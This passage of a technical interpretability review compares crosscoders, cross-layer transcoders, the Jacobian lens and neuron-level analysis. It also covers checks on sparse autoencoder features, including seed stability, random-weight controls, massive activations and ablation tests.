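which runs from 1, if one layer accounts for everything, to 8, if all layers count equally. For norm coherence, $s_\ell$ is the length of the decoder direction at layer $\ell$. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the feature's strength when the experimenter sets layer $\ell$'s input to zero. If removing one layer changes the strength by 90%, removing another changes it by 30% and the rest have no effect, functional coherence is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.3.

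On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, but the measurement alone doesn't establish this. When the residual stream carries a variable forward unchanged, an encoder needs to read it only once. In the small network, an encoder that reads "French" only from layer 1 has a functional coherence of 1, even though the variable is present at all three layers and the crosscoder describes it correctly.

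The features' content is better evidence. Demou and colleagues used a language model to label each feature by whether the tokens that activate it share a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits or closing brackets. For Gemma-2-2B, it labeled 405 of the standard crosscoder's features as semantic and 6,624 as surface patterns.

Demou and colleagues factorised the weights, so that every feature's directions across layers come from a small set of shared components instead of eight independent matrices. They also hid each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer. A feature that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. With both changes, the judge classified 3,319 features in Gemma-2-2B as semantic and 4,153 as surface patterns. Across the four models, the number of semantic features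 was 3 to 13 times as high as before.

Functional coherence roughly doubled on Pythia-410M, but only when Demou and colleagues used both changes together. Some increase was likely in any case, since training hides layers in much the same way as the measure does. The results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that the two changes help with different things:

| | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised, layers hidden |
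|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 87.0% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Average probing score (F1) | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The probing score measures how well features identify known properties of a text, such as its topic, its language or the profession of the person it describes. The factorised crosscoder scored highest on all four models. Sharing weights between features seems to have been enough to produce this advantage. It did not come from features drawing on more layers, because factorisation alone did not raise functional coherence. Making the features depend on more layers lowered the score by 5 to 9 points.

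The reconstruction figures put crosscoders at a greater disadvantage than is apparent, because about 64 active features have to reconstruct eight vectors, while each separate autoencoder reconstructs only one. Demou and colleagues trained each variant once per model and warn that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, does not always reliably separate semantic features from surface patterns. They judged only the version with both changes, so it is unclear from the counts which change produced the extra semantic features.

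### Transcoders that write to later layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, wanted latent variables that trace a computation from one step to the next. Their cross-layer transcoder imitates the feedforward blocks. At each layer $l$, it turns the block's input $x^l$ into sparse features $a^l$, and it predicts the block's output $y^l$ from the features found at that layer and all earlier ones:

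$$a^l=\sigma(W^l_{\text{enc}}x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}a^{l'}.$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest features. The transcoder reads a feature once, at the layer where it appears, and the feature can write in a different direction at that layer and each later one. In the three-layer network, one feature at layer 1 writes (1, 0) to the first block's output, nothing to the second and (0, 1) to the third. Unlike a crosscoder, a transcoder never uses a later layer to explain an earlier one.

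The transcoder can still misdescribe the mechanism. In the small network, layer 3 copied the French signal from the first coordinate to the second. If an experimenter erased the first coordinate after layer 2, layer 3 would have nothing to copy, but the transcoder's feature, already computed at layer 1, would still write (0, 1). One latent variable with arrows to several layers is a shorter description than a chain of copies, but it hides each copy's dependence on the one before.

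Circuit tracing connects the features into a diagram called an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues write the direct influence of one feature on another as

$$\text{influence}=f\,J\,g,$$

where $f$ is the direction the first feature writes, $g$ is the direction the second reads, and $J$ is a matrix that carries small changes from one place to the other. The two features can belong to different positions as well as different layers, because $J$ includes the information that attention moves. To keep the calculation linear, researchers hold the attention weights at the values they had for the prompt. The graph can therefore show that information about "Martha" reached a later verb, but it leaves out why attention chose "Martha" as its source.

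Anthropic's researchers have used these graphs to study planning, multilingual processing and jailbreaks. Outside Anthropic, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explained about 70% to 80% of the variance. The transcoders had a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Both scores measure how much of the graph runs through features rather than reconstruction error, so a person may still be unable to interpret the features in a high-scoring graph.

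### How many features each layer gets

A transcoder for all layers has to decide where to spend its features. Circuit tracing originally left this to JumpReLU, a function that switches a feature on above a learned threshold, with a penalty on the total number of active features. The simplest alternative is to activate the same number at every layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, instead rank all features at all layers for each token and keep the top 360. They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers:

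| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Features that stopped activating |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Ten features per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Shared budget across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU came from using a fixed number of features. Sharing the budget between layers added only half a percentage point. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to its penalty, so it might have done better with a different one. But here it used more features and still reconstructed every layer less accurately than the shared budget did.

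Reconstruction difficulty varied much more by layer than by method. With ten features per layer, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 and less than 4% in the last. Under the shared budget, layer 16 received 14.4 features per token and layer 36 received 0.9, which improved reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine.

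These counts depend partly on the ranking method, so they don't measure how many variables the network handles at each depth. Layer 3 received 13.8 features even though it was easy to reconstruct. The ranking multiplies a feature's activation by the combined length of everything it can write. A feature at layer 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to all 36 layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{36}=6$, while a similar feature at layer 36 has a length of 1. With equal activations, the early feature scores six times as high. The last layers also needed few features of their own because earlier features had already explained part of their output. Layer 36 can therefore have a low count even if it is very active.

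The method also takes a lot of compute. A 36-layer model needs a separate decoder for each of 666 pairs of layers. With 32,768 features per layer and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the decoders have about 89 billion weights in total, while the model itself has 8 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times as fast by computing only with the active features.

The transcoder receives the model's true activations at every layer when these reconstruction errors are measured. This is an easier test than replacing all the feedforward blocks at once, which would feed each layer the errors of the layers before it. If each replacement preserved 99% of the signal it received, 36 in a row would preserve only 70%. Real errors may partly cancel or grow faster than this, so a transcoder's accuracy on one layer at a time is weak evidence of how well a fully replaced model would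 work.

### Reading every layer in the same terms

Crosscoders and transcoders learn a separate direction for each layer because the network might encode a variable differently at each depth. If the directions were the same in every layer, a single dictionary would be enough. The oldest test of this is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ directly to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. It often produces readable words in late layers and nonsense in early ones.

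Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for the missing layers. The researchers measured how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final vector at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t'\ge t,\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

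This is the Jacobian lens. It returns a ranked list of the words that a vector tends to make the model say, now or later. In the three-layer network, the vector for French after layer 2 is $(a,0)$, but the output matrix expects $(a,a)$. The logit lens would look for French in the wrong direction. The Jacobian lens multiplies by

$$J_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(a,0)$ into $(a,a)$.

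In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". At the last few layers, it showed only the rest of the word. The sequence resembles a latent variable whose value changes as the computation advances, and the same kind of readout works at each stage.

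In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produced mostly noise, and in the last few layers it showed the next token. The layers in between were readable, and the researchers compare them to a global workspace, a neuroscientific term for a small shared store that many processes in the brain can read. They describe the workspace's contents at each layer as a sum of at most about 25 lens directions, with no negative weights. This sum never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

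A small share of variance can have a large effect on the model's output. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every position in the text, they swapped the chosen item's direction with another item's. When they used lens directions, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then repeated the test with more general concept vectors, which they split into two parts scaled to the same size. The part that lens directions could express held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remaining part.

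Lens directions have a built-in advantage here because the researchers define them by their effect on output words. The failure of the other 93% is more surprising, and it shows that judging dictionaries by reconstruction is risky. A sparse autoencoder could explain 90% of the variance at a layer and, in the worst case, miss everything the model can report about its own reasoning.

The lens can also miss variables that affect the output. When the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked for that word, it correctly supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The label did appear when they asked for the part of speech. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases. The variables that earlier experimenters planted in small networks, such as parse-tree nodes and hidden Markov states, seem more like this grammatical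 information than like a word the model is about to output.

### Do directions keep their meaning?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the neurons in feedforward blocks to test whether layers share common coordinates. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a vector that means "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the writer of the fourth Gospel. Because this vector is fixed, researchers can move the neuron's output to another layer and check whether it still means "John" there.

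Shone and Dunlap found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. They added the same vector at both layers, so they did not have to match two separately fitted dictionaries. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. If such vectors work the same way at most depths, much of the apparent change between layers in separate dictionaries may come from the dictionaries themselves.

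Shone and Dunlap's claim can be consistent with the Jacobian lens because it covers only most layers, which allows for exceptions at both ends. If coordinates never changed, $J_\ell$ would be close to the identity matrix and the logit lens would work everywhere. But the middle layers could share coordinates with one another and not with the output. $J_{10}$ and $J_{20}$ would then be similar to each other, and neither would be close to the identity.

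*J-space, open models* (Elie) finds that the lens directions for 4,096 common tokens in Qwen3-1.7B fall into three blocks of similar layers, with one near the input, a long one in the middle and a short one near the output. An AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously, and Elie, who is not a specialist, cautions that the designs may not make sense to someone who is. The similarity measure also ignores rotation, because it compares the angles and lengths within one layer's set of directions with those in another's. Two layers that stored every word in the same arrangement but turned by 90 degrees would get a perfect score. The middle block therefore shows that relations between words are stable there, but not that the directions themselves are, which can be tested by moving a vector between layers.

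The same experiments measured how far forward in the text a small change at each layer has an effect. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter of the effect on the current one, and only 3% to 6% at the deepest layers. The influence faded with distance at every layer, most slowly near the input and fastest near the output. In windows of 128 tokens, changes in the middle layers seemed to keep a nearly constant influence after the first dozen tokens, as one might expect of a workspace that keeps information available, but this was mostly due to the short window. In Qwen, the effect at 96 tokens was 56% of the effect at 12 tokens in the short window, but 26% when Elie used windows of 4,096 tokens.

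The main evidence for drift comes from tracking the direction that separates two kinds of text, such as negated and plain sentences, across layers. Henry (2026) did this for 17 concepts in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, a post on a personal research blog. The directions rotated from layer to layer while the network was forming the concept, then settled. Henry then deleted each concept's direction either at the layer where the two kinds of text were furthest apart or slightly later, after the direction had settled. The later deletion had a larger effect in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. For negation in GPT-2-XL, 59% of the separation remained after the early deletion and 31% after the later one.

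Henry takes this as a sign that the settled direction is the one that matters. A simpler explanation is that an early deletion gives the network more layers to rebuild the concept from other information. Henry's control of deleting a random direction at the same layer can't rule this out. The later deletion also worked better in only 44% of the Gemma combinations.

The rotation, if it is real, can happen without the coordinates changing. In the three-layer network, the direction that separates French from other texts turns by 45 degrees between layers 2 and 3 only because layer 3 adds a second component. The first coordinate keeps its meaning throughout. Moving a neuron's output tests the meaning of one component, while Henry's method follows the sum of all components, which can rotate even if each component keeps its meaning. On present evidence, this explanation is the most natural way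 to reconcile the two results, at least for the middle layers. The Jacobian lens still gives reason to expect that the coordinates do change near the output.

### More than one residual stream

All these methods assume a single residual stream, and some newer designs do not have one. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu and colleagues gave a Transformer several parallel streams and let training decide how the layers read from them and mix them. If the rows of $H_\ell$ are the streams at one position, a simple version of the update is

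$$H_{\ell+1}=A_\ell H_\ell+b_\ell\,F_\ell(c_\ell^\top H_\ell).$$

The weights $c_\ell$ combine the streams into a single input for the layer $F_\ell$, the weights $b_\ell$ distribute the layer's output among the streams, and the matrix $A_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. An ordinary residual connection has one stream and sets all three to 1. Kerce and Fox split the stream to make a network easier to interpret, while Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve training.

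Mixing between streams can spread a variable across them, much as attention spreads it across positions. Suppose each of two streams keeps 90% of its own content at every layer and takes 10% of the other's. A variable that starts entirely in the first stream is split 90 to 10 after one layer and about 55 to 45 after ten. If training instead brings $A_\ell$ close to the identity, the variable stays in the stream where a layer wrote it, and features could gather in one stream.

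Fitting a separate autoencoder to each stream would bring back the double counting, this time across streams as well as layers. Concatenating the streams before fitting a dictionary avoids that. But which stream a variable sits in is partly a matter of convention. When the mixing weights are the same for every input, one can replace the streams with certain combinations of them and adjust the weights to compensate, much as one can rotate a single residual stream. This can spread a feature from one stream over several.

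## Checks by intervention, retraining and random controls

A dictionary of features can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network it describes, so researchers test it by retraining it from a new random seed, fitting one to a network with random weights, or deleting its features while the network runs. If a feature disappears when only the seed changes, the data and the fitting method did not determine it. If a random network yields equally readable features, readability is no evidence that training created the features in the trained network. If deleting a feature leaves the output unchanged, later layers probably don't depend on it, unless they have another copy of the information. A feature can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

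### The same data with another seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders trained on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

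These percentages also depend on the fitting method. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of feature strengths had more overlap between seeds than TopK autoencoders, which only limit how many features are active. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature can be interpretable even if it exists only because of the seed. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active.

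Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what happens to the missing features. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was 75%. Most features reappeared nearly always, and a smaller group almost never did. This average is much higher than 42%, but the dictionaries were smaller, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

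They argue that different seeds often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. For example, one run might cover a three-dimensional region with features along the three axes, while another may use a rotated set that includes the direction (1, 1, 1), whose cosine similarity with each axis is 0.58. By the 0.7 rule, this feature is missing from the first dictionary, even though both dictionaries cover the same region. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis, limited to part of the space.

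A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about as well on other runs, which supports the idea that these features occupy a similar region each time. However, that region covers about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or some 460, compared with 80% for the stable features. A person can't interpret a region that large as a single variable, even if it reappears reliably.

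The stable features also contributed more to the reconstruction and to the network's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much both got worse. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

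### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained an autoencoder at each of several layers. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it most, and used the description to judge whether tokens in other passages were correctly marked as activating it. The scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks in the larger models, but differed more in the smallest ones.

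A random network can produce readable features because it treats each token consistently. The token "penalty" has its own embedding, which random weights map to roughly the same direction each time. An autoencoder can find that direction, and "the word penalty" describes the resulting feature very well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance, even though the rest of the network was fully trained.

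Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones with another measure, the spread of each feature's activity over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained networks, as expected if deeper features respond to more abstract properties, while in random networks each feature's activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every layer. They stress that their result is a criticism of the scores and does not show that autoencoders miss what trained networks have learned.

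The same control would help in studies of persistence, since even an untrained Transformer's vectors become more alike across positions with depth. If features last longer in the deeper layers of a trained network but not in those of a copy with random weights, they are stronger evidence of learned variables.

### A few huge activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these massive activations distort comparisons between seeds. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component.

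A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this direction in many ways. If the vector is (100, 0), one run may use a single feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 100. Another may use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 83.3, so that their second coordinates cancel. Deleting one of the two leaves (50, −66.7) or (50, 66.7), which is far from (100, 0) in both coordinates. Each feature therefore looks extremely important in an ablation test, although another seed would produce different features.

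Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting each one increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. This doesn't contradict the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed large random samples of features. Only about 1% of features are fragments of the dominant direction, so they hardly affect the average over a random sample but can fill the top of a ranking.

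Penalising feature strengths largely prevents the problem. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 100 and the pair has 167, so the penalty favours the single feature. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with a penalty on strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
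| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 95% |

Delisle and Tan's own correction works with any kind of autoencoder. They subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, agreement on the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, removing from the ranking features that point partly along the dominant direction raised agreement to 77.5–96%.

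Crosscoders had the same problem. On four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 crosscoder features reappeared with another seed. After the correction, 83% to 93% did. Rescaling the inputs or removing a random direction helped much less. A ranking of uncorrected crosscoder features by importance could therefore consist almost entirely of features that wouldn't reappear with another seed.

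The distortion varies with depth and position. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer, where 96% of the top features reappeared without correction. Comparing layers without the correction could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that middle layers have less definite variables. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the effect came from the first token. Excluding it reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but made little difference in Qwen-2.5-7B.

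A dominant direction can also inflate reconstruction scores. If 99% of the variance lies along one direction, an autoencoder that reproduces that direction perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. Delisle and Tan's Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The correction also made it easier to find features that control grammar. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and changed their activations to make a model switch between "is" and "are". An attempt counted as a success only if the model didn't also switch when a noun other than the subject changed. On Pythia-1.4B, success rose from 0% to 37.5%, but on GPT-2 it reached only 7.1%. Across the whole dictionary, agreement between seeds remained at 44% to 68% after the correction, so massive activations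 explain the instability of the most important features but not of most others.

### Deleting single-token features

Ablation results are easiest to check when a feature's meaning is undisputed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. They deleted these features one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, deleting the feature lowered the score significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength.

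The direct effect of deleting a feature increased with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, with BatchTopK autoencoders, deletion lowered the score by 0.006 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.182 in the last quarter. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 0.182 reduces the word's odds by about 17%. But early deletions caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as late deletions did. A test that measured only the direct effect on the output would therefore underrate early features.

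"Causally necessary" is a strong description of these results. A feature for "dog" is active when the model has just read "dog", and the same word seldom comes next. A lower score for "dog" shows that the feature's direction affects the output, but the model's prediction may not depend on it. Cho and colleagues also selected features whose directions resembled a word's embedding, so the intervention could lower that word's score almost by construction. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases when they compared these features with others that had similar alignment.

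The kind of autoencoder mattered too. Deleting a feature left the word close to its previous rank in a readout at the same layer for about 96% to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a published collection of autoencoders, but for 62% to 71% of those from GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, meaning that other features make up for a deleted one. But the full-depth tests used LlamaScope only with Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only with Gemma models, so the difference could come from the networks. The figure for GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B was also high, at 91%. Comparisons within a single model are more reliable, and they also show differences. For the same words, deleting BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more than deleting GemmaScope features did.

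### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

These checks treat disagreement between dictionaries as a warning. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that some disagreement is expected even if a true list of features exists. They call the features on this list atomic. They assume that the list has $M$ directions, that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them, and that the features appear in every combination. Under conditions on the directions like those for unique sparse recovery, no other dictionary can reproduce all the vectors with fewer active features. A dictionary with a shorter list must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once. For example, if 32 features are always enough with the true list, a shorter list will sometimes need at least 64.

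Their second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. With a suitable limit on active features, such a dictionary recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one recovers these and some rarer ones. A feature in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger dictionary. They tested this on two embedding models, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

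The theory also covers trees, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. In a tree, the directions are not unique. For example, let $a$ be the direction for music and $b$ the direction for jazz. A text about jazz might have the vector $2a+b$, which equals $3a+(b-a)$. The second version still has one feature for music and one for jazz, active on the same texts, but its jazz direction is $b-a$. A researcher who compared only directions might count the two jazz features as different. Comparing when features are active is therefore a fairer test of agreement for hierarchical variables.

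The results fit the theory, but the theory predicts only that "many" features will persist, because its theorems contain unspecified constants, so a result of 50% would not have refuted it either. Frequent words might also produce persistent features in a random network, which a control like Heap and colleagues' could check. The embedding models return one vector for a whole text, so the experiments don't test whether atomic features keep their identity across positions or layers.

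### Transcoder features that match neurons

At least in transcoders, features may keep recurring simply because many of them match single neurons, the hidden units of the feedforward blocks that transcoders imitate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the original blocks. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron. Such features were rare in early layers but accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late ones.

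They then trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the other run, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, including 10,500 neuron features. The number of stable features only roughly doubled while the dictionary grew about thirtyfold, which helps explain why larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. But just over half of the stable features at the largest size did not match a neuron, so neurons can't account for all of the agreement.

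Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how small changes to the input affect the outputs of the transcoder and the original block. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the contributions of features that matched 28 neurons known to perform addition, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

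A preliminary test extended the comparison to two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This adds to the doubt about whether the connections between a cross-layer transcoder's features match the network's own steps. But the results don't directly apply to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. That stream adds up the outputs of many blocks and attention layers, so there is less reason to expect its features to match the neurons of any one block.

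### The case for studying neurons directly

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was largely mistaken. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different meanings.

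Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. The figure is therefore more an estimate about strong activations than a measured property of the network.

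Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many small feedforward blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Another model used these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was easy because the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron.

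Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output can be clearer than what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Deleting a single neuron may therefore have little effect even when its meaning is clear and relevant.

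### What learned dictionaries still offer

Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison also provides some of the best arguments for keeping dictionaries. They looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each chosen feature activated most strongly on its phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of phrases, and neurons for almost none. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but less readable over their whole range. Transcoders also reconstructed the block's output more accurately. However, some of what they reconstruct evidently matters little for prediction, because a network that kept only its strongest neurons, with an added linear correction, predicted tokens more like the original than a network that used transcoders.

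How few neurons a model needs is also in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is sparse relative to the network, but far too many neurons for a person to read through.

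The reply also suggests that dividing text among experts can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly sports text to one expert, its neurons will respond to few unrelated subjects because the expert rarely receives text about them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not run this test on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading laboratories' closed models.

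Even if superposition is rare, neurons could still be the wrong units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that perpendicular features may not line up with neurons. For example, two neurons could represent formality along (1, 1) and sentiment along (1, −1). Each neuron would respond to both concepts, although there are no more concepts than neurons. A learned dictionary could separate the two concepts, while examining each neuron on its own would show only a mixture of them.

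### Neurons as latent variables

Neurons have an advantage over fitted features because they are fixed for a given network, apart from their order and harmless changes of sign and scale, and there is no dictionary to retrain. Researchers can't rotate the neurons inside a block as they can the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A second network trained from another seed could still have different neurons.

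A neuron can at most represent a latent variable of the data, or part of one. It isn't itself a latent variable in the structured sense, because its value can be computed exactly from the text and doesn't have to be inferred. The architecture also doesn't specify how a neuron's value at one position relates to its value at the next, as a hidden Markov model does for its states.

To place line breaks, for example, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. That count is a structured latent variable, since it increases with every token and returns to zero at each break. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, each most active at a particular point in the line, and seven of them each closely followed a single neuron. Reading one of these neurons would reveal only whether the count was near a certain value. To recover the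 count itself, a researcher would have to find the whole group and work out how activity passes from one neuron to the next as the line gets longer. The researcher could then test whether the model uses the count by shifting that activity during a run and checking whether the line break moves by the expected number of characters.
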